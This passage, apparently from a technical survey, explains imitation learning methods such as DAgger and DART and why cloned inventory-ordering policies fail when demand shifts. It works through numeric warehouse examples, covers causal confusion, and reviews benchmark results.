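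Their remedy uses a rough rating of how late each intervention came. If one stretch of driving triggered a takeover and an equally or more alert expert let another stretch pass, the first was probably worse. A model learns from such comparisons to score how bad actions are, and training then penalises actions that score badly, even in states the expert never labelled. On a simulated highway, with over 2,200 human interventions, 34 percent of runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 percent for HG-DAgger. At a simulated intersection, the two methods completed the task about equally often.

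The learner can also decide when to ask the expert for help. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, which asks when several copies of the policy disagree or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that such uncertainty estimates can fluctuate during training and may not match when a person would step in. The copies can also agree on a bad action. For example, if five copies had all learned to order the amount demanded the day before, they would agree perfectly while the stock stayed too low.

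*Reward-DAgger* (2026) bases its requests to the expert on a model that scores the robot's progress. It was tested on three robot tasks against two other methods. After the last round, it was 10 points ahead of both on one task, level with the better one on another, and five points behind on the third.

### Adding noise instead of running the clone

A builder who does not want an unfinished clone to place real orders can add noise to the expert's actions instead, as in Zhang and colleagues' method. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose this noise to resemble the clone's errors:

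1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and the builder trains a clone on them.
2. The builder measures how the clone's actions differ from the expert's on the recorded states, including which actions tend to be wrong together.
3. The builder scales this pattern to the error expected from the finished clone and adds noise of that size to the next demonstrations.

For a single order quantity, step 3 sets the size of the noise directly. In a network with eleven reorder links, the measurements in step 2 also determine how to spread the noise among the links.

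In experiments by Laskey and colleagues, DART matched DAgger's performance on four simulated walking and running tasks. During data collection on the hardest, a humanoid, the noise DART added to the expert's actions lowered the expert's reward by only 5 percent, while DAgger's policies scored over 80 percent below the expert. Noise of a fixed size, equal in every direction, did poorly. When four people taught a real robot to reach an object in a cluttered cupboard, DART succeeded 79 percent of the time and plain cloning 49 percent. Doubling the factor that scales the noise lowered DART's rate to 72 percent, perhaps because the robot became too hard to control.

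The theory behind DART is weaker than DAgger's. For a loss between 0 and 1, the clone's total loss differs between the noisy demonstrations and its own runs by at most $T\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ measures how different the two sets of runs are. Without noise, $D$ is infinite if the clone does something that a deterministic expert never does. Noise makes $D$ finite, but the bound is informative only if $D$ is below 2. Laskey and colleagues also note that noise doesn't help if the clone can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

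The expert need not work against noise. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, record clean interventions and then shift the recorded states by computer. They use the clone's errors as it follows the recorded path in simulation to estimate how far to shift the states. A simple controller then labels each shifted state with an action that steers back to the path.

The expert was a planning program that stepped in when a robot arm got stuck or was about to collide. After five rounds on a two-dimensional reaching task, HG-DAgger succeeded 87.3 percent of the time and the calibrated method 89.3 percent. Averaged over all rounds, the calibrated method led by 2.8 points. Among fixed shift sizes, large ones worked best in the first round and small ones by the fourth, but the calibrated method matched the best fixed size without a search. In a more realistic three-dimensional task,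 the calibrated method succeeded 68.8 percent of the time after one round, compared with 57.4 percent for HG-DAgger, though these figures are less certain.

If a warehouse planner follows a known order-up-to rule, labels for shifted stock levels are just as easy to calculate, because having five fewer units in stock means ordering five more.

### Planners as experts, and the cost of labels

Using an optimisation program as the expert avoids lag and fatigue. *Deep-MPC* (Espin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a battery charger this way. The expert was a rolling-horizon optimiser with access to the battery's internal state and physical parameters. The clone received only recent measurements such as voltage, temperature and current. The parameters varied between runs but stayed fixed within each one, so the clone could infer something about them from those measurements.

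Training began with 500 simulated charging runs of 200 steps each. DAgger then added 15 rounds of 100 runs, with $\beta$ halving each round, and the researchers kept the last clone. Over 100 test simulations, the difference between its current and the expert's averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 2.66 amperes in a permitted range of −10 to 10. The clone stayed within the voltage and temperature limits in most cases, but it was not guaranteed to do so. Espin and colleagues compared it with the optimiser but not with a plain clone, so the results don't show how much DAgger itself contributed.

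The same 2,000 30-day runs would need 60,000 inventory labels. At one minute per label, a planner would need 1,000 hours. Barati and Hu's stochastic program, which estimates future demand from past demand, takes about 10.3 seconds per run, so it could produce the labels in under six hours.

Their clairvoyant planner takes 0.84 seconds per run, but it solves each run only once. DAgger needs a new solution for every state the clone reaches, because the original plan assumed different stock. If solving time is proportional to the days remaining, these solutions would take about 13 seconds per run, longer than the stochastic program takes. Labeling every state is therefore practical with a solver, but a builder who relies on a planner has to choose which states to label.

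DAgger covers only the states that its training simulator can produce, however many labels the expert provides. Suppose the simulator always draws demand averaging 30 units a day. The clone's mistakes can still lead to very low or very high stock, and the expert can label those states. But no round includes a month with demand averaging 45 units a day, so $\varepsilon_N$ does not measure how well the clone would order in such a month.

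## What a change in demand does to a cloned policy

The simplest example is a warehouse where customers buy exactly 20 units every period. Orders take two periods to arrive, and customers wait if stock runs out. The expert expects demand to stay at its latest value. It sets its order-up-to target at three periods of forecast demand plus 12 units of safety stock, so the target is always 72. The builder records these targets and trains a clone to output them. Every label is 72, so the clone learns the constant 72 and has zero held-out error.

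In period 1, demand steps up to 30 and stays there. Negative stock in the table is a backlog.

| Period | Demand | Clone's order | Expert's order | Clone's closing stock | Expert's closing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 60 | −8 | −8 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | −18 | −18 |
| 4 and later | 30 | 30 | 30 | −18 | 12 |

The expert's target moves to 102 and its stock returns to 12, while the clone keeps a permanent backlog of 18 units. With a holding cost of 1 per unit and a shortage cost of 9, the clone costs 162 a period and the expert 12. This difference of 150 applies in 27 of the 30 periods, for a total of 4,050. All of it comes from one order. In period 2 the expert orders 30 units to replace what customers took and 30 more to reach the higher target, while the clone orders only the first 30. From then on both order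 30 a period, so a chart of the clone's orders would look normal.

These figures depend on when orders arrive. In Amiri and colleagues' sequence of events, a target with a two-period lead time has to cover three periods of demand, which leaves 72 − 60 = 12 units before the step and 72 − 90 = −18 after it. The retail ordering policy in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) also needs three weeks of forecasts for a two-week lead time. If a simulator delivered every order one period early, the failure would not appear, because a target of 72 would cover only two periods and leave 12 units in stock even at the higher demand.

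A fall in demand does less damage. At 10 units a period, the clone would hold 42 units at a cost of 42 a period, compared with the expert's 12. A small rise can even make the clone look better than the expert. If demand rose only to 24, the clone would end each period with no stock, no backlog and no cost, but it would also have no safety stock to cover random variation in demand.

### What steady demand leaves out of the records

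The demonstrations contain only one point on the expert's rule, a target of 72 for a forecast of 20. Every rule that passes through that point has zero error on the demonstrations, including "always 72" and "three times the forecast plus 12".

Random variation in demand widens the range of forecasts only a little. Suppose demand has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, and the expert's forecast is the average of the last ten periods. Nearly all forecasts then lie between 18 and 22, and nearly all targets between 66 and 78. A clone that ignores the forecast and always answers 72 is typically wrong by only 1.9 units in these conditions, but by 30 units at a demand of 30.

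A clone that does use the forecast must still extrapolate far beyond the data, since 30 is about 16 standard deviations from the average forecast. A straight line fitted to the records gives a target of 102, the same as the expert's. A model built from decision trees gives a constant answer outside its training range, so its target would be at most about 78, which would leave a backlog of 12 and cost 108 a period. Both models fit the old records closely, so held-out error gives little reason to prefer one.

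Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) state the general problem in *Learning When to Stop*. If the states the expert visits in training do not overlap with those it visits in use, even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine the expert's actions in the new states. Their method lets the clone stop when another policy that fits all the demonstrations would act differently. In the example, "always 72" and "three forecasts plus 12" first differ in period 2, when the costly order is placed.

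### DAgger under the old demand and under the new

Suppose the builder now runs DAgger in a simulator with demand still at 20. The clone orders up to 72, its stock matches the expert's, and every new label is 72, however many rounds the builder runs. If the builder removes 15 units from the stock, the expert orders 15 more, but its target is still 72. If the clone outputs order quantities rather than targets, these labels can teach it to recover from a wrong stock level.

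When the simulator's demand is 30, the first label is 72, because the latest demand the expert has seen is still 20. Every label after that is 102. If the clone's inputs include the latest demand, its data now contain two points, 20 with 72 and 30 with 102. The line through them is three times demand plus 12, so a linear clone learns the expert's whole rule from one run. A tree-based clone would learn to output 102 for any high demand, so if demand then rose to 40, it would again have a backlog of 18.

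The builder has to simulate the new demand before it happens, or collect labels afterwards while the clone loses 150 a period.

### Splitting the loss

The two causes of failure can be separated by asking which states the clone gets wrong. Let $e(\pi,F)$ be the average difference, in units, between the clone's order and the expert's order in the states that arise when policy $\pi$ places the orders and demand follows $F$. If demand changes from $F$ to $F'$, the clone's error in use is

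$$e(\hat\pi,F') = \underbrace{e(\pi^*,F)}_{\text{held-out error}} + \underbrace{e(\pi^*,F')-e(\pi^*,F)}_{\text{demand shift}} + \underbrace{e(\hat\pi,F')-e(\pi^*,F')}_{\text{policy-induced shift}} .$$

A clone trained on order quantities instead of targets might learn the earlier rule of ordering whatever customers bought in the latest period. After the step, it orders 20 and then 30 every period, as the clone with the fixed target does. It therefore costs the firm the same, but the split over a 30-period run is completely different.

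| Part of the average error, in units | Fixed target of 72 | Orders the latest demand |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | 0 | 0 |
| Demand shift | 29 | 1 |
| Policy-induced shift | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 29 | 29 |

If the expert placed the orders, the latest-demand clone would disagree with it only in period 2. But when the clone places the orders, it never makes up the 30 units missing from its period 2 order, so in every later period the expert would order 30 more units than the clone does. The fixed-target clone is wrong by 30 units from period 2 on, regardless of who placed the earlier orders. In both cases, each error costs 150, except the last two, because those orders arrive after the run ends.

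Here the demand change causes the mistake, and the mistake becomes permanent because the clone fails to correct it. Fixing only that failure would not reduce the total error. DAgger under the old demand, with some disturbance of the stock, would teach the latest-demand clone to order up to 72. This would remove its 28 units of policy-induced error but raise its demand-shift error by the same amount.

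The order of the terms also matters. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) first compares the learner with the expert under expected conditions and then adds the effect of unexpected ones. Both clones match the expert perfectly under the old demand, so this order would attribute the entire gap between clone and expert to the change in demand. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) addresses the same two sources of shift for a drone that must avoid unsafe regions.

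Gahlawat and colleagues point out that some distribution shift remains even if the policy imitates the expert perfectly. They measure the system against the path the expert would follow under expected conditions, and use a second controller to push it back towards that path. This suits an aircraft in a gust of wind. In a warehouse, the expert itself should behave differently when demand changes, so returning to the old pattern of orders would be a mistake.

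### When one observation needs two different orders

If the clone's inputs include the latest demand, the step moves those inputs to values that the demonstrations lacked but doesn't change the expert's rule. This is covariate shift in the strict sense, and training on expert labels from the new range can correct it.

If the clone's only input is the inventory position, the same input can require different orders. At a position of 72, the right order is zero when demand is 20 and 30 when demand is 30. Machine-learning researchers usually call this kind of change in the right output for a given input concept drift. Suppose the builder collects equal numbers of labels at both demand levels, over the same range of stock levels. Squared-error training then produces a target of 87, the average of 72 and 102. This leaves 27 units in stock at low demand and a backlog of 3 at high demand. Either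 outcome costs 27 a period, compared with the expert's 12.

The average target also suits only the mix of demand conditions that produced it. If demand is high in nine periods out of ten, the average target is 99. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that the target it proposes for a policy that cannot observe a variable depends on how common each value of that variable is.

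Demand history can reveal the regime, but it takes longer when demand is random. Without randomness, one period is enough. If demand has a standard deviation of 10, a single period at 30 is only one standard deviation above a mean of 20, and it takes about nine periods averaging 30 for the average to be three standard errors above 20.

An expert who hears about the change in advance has information that the history does not contain. If told about the step on the morning of period 1, the expert would order 50 units at once and have 12 in stock by the end of period 3, one period earlier than in the table. This would save 150. A clone that sees only a position of 52 and a latest demand of 20 cannot tell that morning from an ordinary one.

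*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a learner whose data don't record when holidays occur can wrongly conclude that higher prices sell more tickets. An unrecorded promotion could mislead a cloned ordering policy in the same way.

### Missing sales and lost customers

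If customers leave when the shelves are empty, the firm's sales records show only part of the rise in demand. With a target of 72, the warehouse never has more than 72 units in stock and on order, and each unit takes at least three periods from order to sale, so average sales cannot exceed 24 per period. After demand steps up to 30, sales settle into a repeating cycle of 30, 22 and 20.

A rule that forecasts from average sales would set its next target at 3 × 24 + 12 = 84, well short of 102. The safety stock lets the target catch up. A target of 84 allows sales of 28, which raises the target to 96, enough to serve all 30 customers. Without safety stock, the target would stay at 72, because sales of 24 would produce the same target again.

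The same problem can make DAgger's labels wrong. An expert that works from recorded sales would label the early states with targets around 84 even though true demand is 30. In a simulator, the builder can give the expert the true demand, but the clone should still receive only the sales figures it will have when deployed.

Poor service can also reduce demand. In Barati and Hu's goodwill setting, goodwill falls 10 percent after a stockout and recovers 1 percent otherwise. If this rule is added to the original example, in which customers wait, and goodwill starts at its maximum, the clone runs short in periods 2 to 5, and demand falls from 30 to 19.7 by period 6. Demand then recovers slowly until it passes 24, the most that a target of 72 can support, and another stockout cuts it again.

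From then on, demand moves between about 22 and 24, with a shortage roughly once every eleven periods. The clone's service record looks respectable, but the firm has lost nearly a quarter of its potential demand.

### Clones that repeat past orders

A clone can also learn the wrong reason for an expert's decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking from the light, but it fails to brake for a pedestrian when it drives the car. The same network drives well if the builder masks the dashboard. The paper calls this causal misidentification, now better known as causal confusion.

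Inventory position can mislead a clone as the brake light does. Suppose the demonstrations cover steady demand at both 20 and 30, but the clone sees only the position before ordering. At low demand the expert's position is 52 and it orders 20. At high demand its position is 72 and it orders 30. A linear clone fits both exactly:

$$\text{order} = 0.5 \times \text{position} - 6 .$$

In the records, high positions occur with large orders because the expert has already raised its target. When the clone places the orders and demand steps from 20 to 30, its position falls, so it orders less. It orders 20, 15, 7.5 and then nothing, although its held-out error was zero at both demand levels.

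de Haan and colleagues produced such failures in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. With the same networks and demonstrations, the clones that saw the previous action needed far more data to do equally well, or failed completely. In the game Pong they had a lower validation loss but scored fewer points. The paper also cites driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in which a clone that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out data better. On the road it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for a clone that did not see them.

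To find the true causes of the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues train policies that each ignore some of the inputs, then compare the policies by running them or by checking them against a few expert answers. To earn similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers in one task and tens of thousands in another, many more than their method did.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied the copycat problem, in which a cloned policy learns to repeat the expert's previous action. For example, an expert driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light changes. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the expert at every step except the one when the light changes, but it never drives off when it controls the car itself. They expect the problem when the expert's successive actions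 are strongly correlated and the clone can recover past actions from its inputs.

One test for copying used a small network trained to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a walking humanoid, the mean squared prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the clone. The more predictable a clone's actions were relative to its expert's, the worse it tended to perform.

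An ordering clone easily meets both conditions. It needs the outstanding orders to calculate its inventory position, and under steady demand each order equals the last. If it learns to repeat its previous order, it will keep ordering 20 after the step, and the backlog will grow by 10 a period, reaching 288 units in period 30. The clone is most likely to learn this shortcut when demand is smooth and changes slowly. When demand is independent from one period to the next, the expert's orders vary too, so the previous order is a worse predictor of the next.

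Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. A confounder usually means a hidden common cause, but the clone in de Haan and colleagues' experiments observed every relevant variable, so cloning would recover the expert's rule given unlimited data covering all situations. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to limited data or a limited model, combined with feedback from the clone's own actions.

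The warehouse example shows how the two views differ. If the linear clone also receives the latest demand as an input, at least three rules fit the steady records at both levels: order the latest demand, order half the position minus 6, or follow the expert's own rule. No relevant variable is hidden, and records in which stock and demand varied separately would be enough to choose between the rules. If demand is missing from the inputs, it is a true confounder, and Spencer and colleagues agree that cloning can then fail even with unlimited data.

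*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that diffusion policies often make too little use of past actions, the opposite of the fault seen in earlier experiments. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories did much less harm than earlier work suggested. With a suitable network, the harm appeared mainly when data were scarce and shrank as the researchers added more. This fits Spencer and colleagues' account, although Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

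More data do not always stop a clone from copying its last command. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) cloned a drone pilot program from about 5.5 million frames of simulated flight. The clone's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 test missions. Replacing the last command with one from another frame changed the clone's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal in the same way changed it by only 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the clone copied the measured velocity instead. One round of DAgger raised the success rate to 21 percent, but a second round lowered it to 13 percent.

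Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that no fix for one form of this problem has been shown to work for another. They also identify a form that could arise when a planner corrects a clone's orders. Suppose a firm trains a second model to predict the planner's order minus the clone's order, and gives it the clone's order as an input. The second model can cancel out the clone's order, which makes its training problem identical to cloning the planner from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that this happens however many corrections the firm collects, and they avoid it by leaving the clone's order out of the second model's inputs.

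## Measured results when demand changes

The fixed-target clone lost money in an example with one warehouse, no randomness and a single jump in demand. Few researchers have measured the loss in anything more realistic. The most detailed figures come from gym-invmgmt, the benchmark in which Barati and Hu ran about 30 ordering methods on the same simulated supply chains.

### The inventory benchmark

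The benchmark has two networks. The default one has three factories with limited capacity, two distributors and a single retailer. The other is a chain of five sites in a line. Barati and Hu combined the networks with different kinds of demand to make 22 core scenarios:

- Four have steady demand, with either backlog or lost sales.
- Ten have changing demand that doesn't depend on service. Eight of these combine a trend with a season, and half of those eight add a shock. The other two replay the Walmart sales.
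- Eight have the same trends, seasons and shocks plus the goodwill effect, so stockouts reduce later demand.

Each method ran in every scenario with ten random seeds, for 30 periods per run. The learned policies were not retrained between scenarios. A method's score is its profit as a percentage of what a clairvoyant planner earned in the same scenario.

Two of the learned policies in the main results used imitation. DAgger-B, a blind policy trained with DAgger, uses a graph neural network, whose calculations follow the links between sites. GNN-IL, also a graph network, first cloned the clairvoyant planner's decisions. It then learned by trial and error under steady demand only, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

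The table gives average scores. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across scenarios, not a margin of error.

| Method | Demand information | Steady demand | Changing demand | Service affects demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic program | Informed | 97 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 89 ± 3 |
| Stochastic program | Blind | 92 ± 5 | 61 ± 26 | 58 ± 7 |
| (s, S) rule | Blind | 86 ± 2 | 51 ± 32 | 61 ± 7 |
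| Echelon base-stock rule | Blind | 84 ± 5 | 50 ± 43 | 55 ± 6 |
| Newsvendor rule | Blind | 83 ± 7 | 46 ± 32 | 56 ± 7 |
| Exponential smoothing | Blind | 84 ± 5 | 45 ± 32 | 55 ± 7 |
| DAgger-B | Blind | 95 ± 2 | 33 ± 25 | 59 ± 12 |
| GNN-IL | Graph features | 84 ± 7 | 3 ± 54 | 25 ± 26 |
| PPO-MLP | Informed | 77 ± 9 | 56 ± 35 | 62 ± 23 |
| PPO-Transformer | Informed | 74 ± 6 | 77 ± 13 | 71 ± 12 |
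| Residual RL | Informed | 87 ± 4 | 68 ± 17 | 73 ± 6 |

The four simple rules set their targets differently. An (s, S) rule orders up to $S$ when the inventory position falls to $s$. The newsvendor rule uses the critical ratio, exponential smoothing follows the recent level and trend of demand, and the echelon rule takes the whole supply chain into account.

DAgger-B did better than every other blind method in the table, including the stochastic program, when demand was steady, but worse than all of them when demand changed. GNN-IL's results fell even further. Its average was 3 with a spread of 54, so it must have lost money in at least one scenario.

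### How much of the loss comes from imitation

DAgger-B lost 62 points between steady and changing demand, which Barati and Hu attribute to covariate shift. Other blind methods, which don't use imitation learning, also lost points. The blind stochastic program lost 31, and the four simple rules lost between 34 and 39. By rough subtraction, 23 to 31 points of DAgger-B's loss, at most half, are particular to it.

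The two versions of the stochastic program differ only in the demand information they receive, so comparing them gives the clearest measure of how much that information helps. The informed version was 5 points ahead under steady demand and 38 points ahead under changing demand. But it receives the average path of future demand, including any coming shock. A retailer may know the date of its own promotion, but it can't know the date of a heatwave a month ahead. The 38 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on the gain from better forecasts than to a realistic estimate of it.

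Extra information also helps only if the method can use it. Barati and Hu tested a program that needs less computation because it plans for average demand and ignores variation around it. With the informed forecast, its score under changing demand rose only from 36 to 50. Over all 22 scenarios, the newsvendor rule gained 14 points from the extra information, while exponential smoothing gained less than one.

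DAgger-B may lead under steady demand for the same reason it later fails. The blind stochastic program has to estimate average demand from the few periods it has observed. A network trained on many runs with the same average can store that average in its weights instead of estimating it, which would explain why DAgger-B scored between the blind and informed programs. Once demand changes, the stored average is wrong, as it was for the clone that always output 72.

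The eight goodwill scenarios complicate this account. DAgger-B scored 59 there, about the same as the blind stochastic program and the simple rules, even though the trends, seasons and shocks were the same. Its stockouts may have driven customers away and brought demand back towards a level it could serve. The clairvoyant planner may also be a weaker benchmark in these scenarios. When service affects demand, it has to search for a good plan by simulation, and Barati and Hu don't claim that it finds the best one. Most blind methods scored higher here than in the ten scenarios without goodwill, which fits either explanation.

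Comparing a clone with a clairvoyant planner also mixes the clone's errors with the extra cost of not knowing future demand. In the clinic experiment by Gawas and colleagues, where demand did not shift, the best clone cost 29 percent more than the clairvoyant planner, but the expert it copied already cost 27 percent more. Barati and Hu's main text gives no equivalent score for DAgger-B because it doesn't name the expert. It does describe the policy's behaviour under steady demand as similar to the clairvoyant planner's. The blind stochastic program is the nearest available substitute.

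### Policies trained on varied demand

The last three policies in the table learned by trial and error in simulations that, at the start of every run, changed the demand pattern, the goodwill setting, the treatment of shortages and the amount of noise. PPO-MLP uses an ordinary neural network. PPO-Transformer uses the architecture behind modern language models and treats each site as one item in a sequence. Residual RL learns a correction to a base-stock rule.

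PPO-Transformer did not perform worse when demand changed, while PPO-MLP and Residual RL each dropped about 20 points and DAgger-B dropped much more. Under steady demand, however, PPO-Transformer scored 21 points below DAgger-B.

The three policies also had varied training demand and extra demand information, so these comparisons don't show that reinforcement learning is safer than imitation. PPO-GNN is a closer match for DAgger-B because both use a graph network. Its informed version scored 73 under steady demand and 57 under changing demand. Barati and Hu report that the blind version's average over all the scenarios differed by only about one point, so the extra information explains little of PPO-GNN's advantage. The remaining explanations are the learning method and the training demand.

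GNN-IL helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of training on varied demand. Its training also ended with reinforcement learning, but under steady demand, and it performed worst of all when demand changed. Reinforcement learning evidently did not prepare it for conditions absent from its training. Training DAgger on varied demand would show whether broader training is enough to make an imitation policy work when demand changes, but that experiment is missing.

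The best method for a firm depends largely on how often demand changes. Suppose demand is steady in a fraction $p$ of planning periods and otherwise changes as it does in the benchmark. DAgger-B's average score is then $95p + 33(1-p)$, and the blind (s, S) rule's is $86p + 51(1-p)$. DAgger-B leads by nine points when demand is steady, but its average is higher only if $p$ is above two-thirds. The break-even point against PPO-Transformer is 68 percent. These thresholds are rough, since a percentage point is worth more in a profitable month than in a poor one.

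The clone is also slower than the (s, S) rule in that comparison. DAgger-B takes 0.27 seconds per run, 38 times faster than the blind stochastic program, but the (s, S) rule takes 0.03 seconds and needs no training.

### The Walmart scenarios

Barati and Hu report that DAgger-B held up on the real Walmart sales data but did badly under the artificial trends, seasons and shocks. Their main text gives no separate percentage for the two Walmart scenarios, but the average across all ten changing-demand scenarios is about 33 and the standard deviation is about 25, so the two Walmart scores can't have averaged more than about 82. The other eight scenarios must then have averaged at least 21, and less than 33 if the Walmart scores were above average.

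This is the benchmark's only evidence from real sales, and it is limited to 30 days of demand for one product in one shop. Both networks faced the same demand sequence. Barati and Hu took only the customers' demand from Walmart's data and set the lead times, capacities and costs themselves.

The scaling of these sales also matters. Sales in the window swing sharply from day to day, but they average 20 units, the benchmark's standard demand level and the one used in its steady scenarios. A policy that assumes a fixed average demand could therefore do well on this data, especially if it holds enough safety stock for the swings. A month in which average sales rose from 20 to 30 would test whether the policy can adjust to a change in the average.

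### What the benchmark leaves open

No policy in the main results used behavioural cloning alone. DAgger-B also trained on the expert's corrections, and GNN-IL used reinforcement learning after cloning. A policy that used only cloning could do worse than DAgger-B, or about the same if most of the loss comes from the training demand.

Barati and Hu's main text doesn't describe the demand used to train DAgger-B. They leave it out of their list of policies trained on varied demand and call its performance under steady demand "in-distribution", which suggests that its training demand was steady. If DAgger-B was trained on varied demand, its score of 33 would be much stronger evidence against imitation.

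For many of the learned policies, Barati and Hu trained only one copy per network, so the ten seeds capture variation in demand but not in training. Results for soft actor-critic, another reinforcement-learning method, show that variation from training can be large. Its informed version averaged −13 under steady demand, with a spread of 53, and scored 20 points below the blind version over all 22 scenarios. Extra information should hardly make the best possible policy worse, and Barati and Hu attribute the result to unstable training. Retraining DAgger-B might also change its score considerably.

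The ten changing-demand scenarios are not a random sample of real markets, and results differ widely among them, which the averages don't show. Comparing DAgger-B with the blind stochastic program scenario by scenario would be more reliable, because both faced the same demand. Barati and Hu have released their code, trained policies and merged results, so others can make that comparison.

### Hidden regimes and long lead times

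In another inventory experiment, Haines and Baisa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, simulated one product with lost sales. In both training and testing, average demand switched between 5 and 25 units a day. The chance of a switch was 3 percent each day, so each level lasted 33 days on average. The policies never directly observed which level was in effect.

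The experiment compared a tuned (s, S) rule with two neural networks of similar size. One network took the last five days' demand, the stock and the outstanding orders as input. The other was an LSTM, a network that carries information from one day to the next. Both networks first cloned 50,000 decisions of an (s, S) rule with fixed levels of 81 and 91, then trained with PPO for five million simulated days. The table gives the average reward over 30 test runs of 5,000 days each. The reward is a compressed measure of profit, not an amount of money.

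| Lead time in days | LSTM with memory | Network with five days of demand | Tuned (s, S) rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,738 | 1,724 | 1,625 |
| 3 | 1,185 | 1,004 | 771 |
| 6 | 777 | 431 | 137 |
| 10 | 329 | 151 | −201 |

Memory made no significant difference without a lead time, but with a ten-day lead time the LSTM earned more than twice as much as the network without memory. Every method did worse as lead times grew, partly because demand could switch while an order was on its way. Even a manager who knew today's demand regime would have a 23 percent chance of facing the other one ten days later.

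Haines and Baisa don't report how the clones performed before reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much imitation contributed. It does show that a blind policy can lose heavily under regimes it trained on if it has too little memory to identify them. This could explain some of DAgger-B's loss, because gym-invmgmt's basic observation includes only the latest demand.

A longer history does not always improve results. Barati and Hu also tested a version of PPO-Transformer that combined four successive observations, and it scored 59 under changing demand, well below the original's 77. The size of the LSTM's advantage is also uncertain, because Haines and Baisa trained each network only once per lead time and some were still improving when training ended.

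Haines and Baisa's (s, S) rule was also a weak baseline at the longest lead time. Its best setting had an order-up-to target of only 75 units. Because at least 11 days pass between ordering a unit and selling it, that target supports sales of at most about 7 units a day, less than half of average demand. A rule that switched between two targets based on an estimate of the regime would be a harder test, and they suggest one for future work.

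### Delivery routes under four demand patterns

Greif and colleagues tested their delivery policy, which imitates a clairvoyant planner, on four kinds of demand. In three of them, the distribution stayed fixed over time and was normal, uniform or bimodal (clustered around two levels). In the fourth, which they call contextual, demand depended on two to six of eight observed features. These features are like the promotion calendar or weather forecast that a real firm might use.

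The table shows the percentage by which each method's cost exceeds the clairvoyant planner's. Both comparison methods are rolling-horizon planners. One uses average past demand, and the other uses three samples of demand for the current period and averages for later periods.

| Demand pattern | Imitation policy | Planner with average demand | Planner with three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 7.7 | 33.7 | 13.6 |
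| Normal | 16.2 | 17.7 | 13.3 |
| Uniform | 30.1 | 35.8 | 27.3 |
| Bimodal | 39.6 | 43.0 | 92.1 |

The imitation policy came closest to the clairvoyant planner when demand changed with the features. Those changes did little harm because the policy received the features for the current and later periods. The policy did much worse under bimodal demand, where nothing it observed indicated which cluster the next demand would come from.

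The contextual result comes from a test that favoured the policy. Greif and colleagues generated demand from features and products of pairs of features, and their policy estimates demand from the same kinds of terms. Real promotions and weather may not affect demand through a formula that the policy's designer guessed in advance. No test trained the policy on one demand pattern and ran it on another, so we can't tell from these figures how it would respond to an unexpected change.

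Having the clairvoyant planner look three periods ahead instead of six cut the processor time needed to generate training labels from 311 hours to 10. The average excess cost barely changed, from 23.4 to 23.3 percent, but results got worse for contextual demand, where looking further ahead is more useful. Testing only with a fixed demand distribution would not have revealed this.

### Taxis, power and computing

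Outside inventory, the evidence is thin. Most of the relevant experiments change something other than demand, or retrain the policy for the new conditions.

In *Learning-based Online Optimization for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Fleet Control*, Jungel, Parmentier and colleagues (2023) cloned a clairvoyant planner that assigned taxis in Manhattan and moved empty ones to where customers would appear. The training examples came from weekday requests between 9 and 10 a.m. in one January week. With 2,000 taxis, their best policy earned 4.6 percent more than a greedy dispatcher, which considers only current requests.

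The cloned policy's advantage grew to an average of 13.1 percent when requests were more frequent. At lower request rates, it still beat the greedy dispatcher, while a planner that relied on one sampled future did worse than the greedy dispatcher. The cloned policy failed to beat the greedy dispatcher in one artificial case, where there were only 500 taxis and the goal was to serve as many customers as possible.

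Jungel and colleagues seem to have fitted the policy again for each scenario, since they list their learned weights for a particular fleet size and request rate. If so, these results show that the method works across levels of demand, but not that one trained policy can cope with a change in demand. They also tried a more flexible neural network, which matched the planner's training decisions more closely but performed worse with small fleets because it had overfitted.

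Electricity companies face a similar problem when they decide which generators to switch on before demand arrives. In *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), policies trained only by imitation matched between 98.9 and 99.6 percent of their teachers' decisions for individual generators, but still caused power shortfalls. With 100 generators, 99 percent agreement would mean an average of one wrong generator setting at each decision, and a generator left off by mistake can't always start in time to help. The paper attributes the shortfalls to small errors that led the policy into situations its teacher would not have reached. This is policy-induced shift, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a change in demand.

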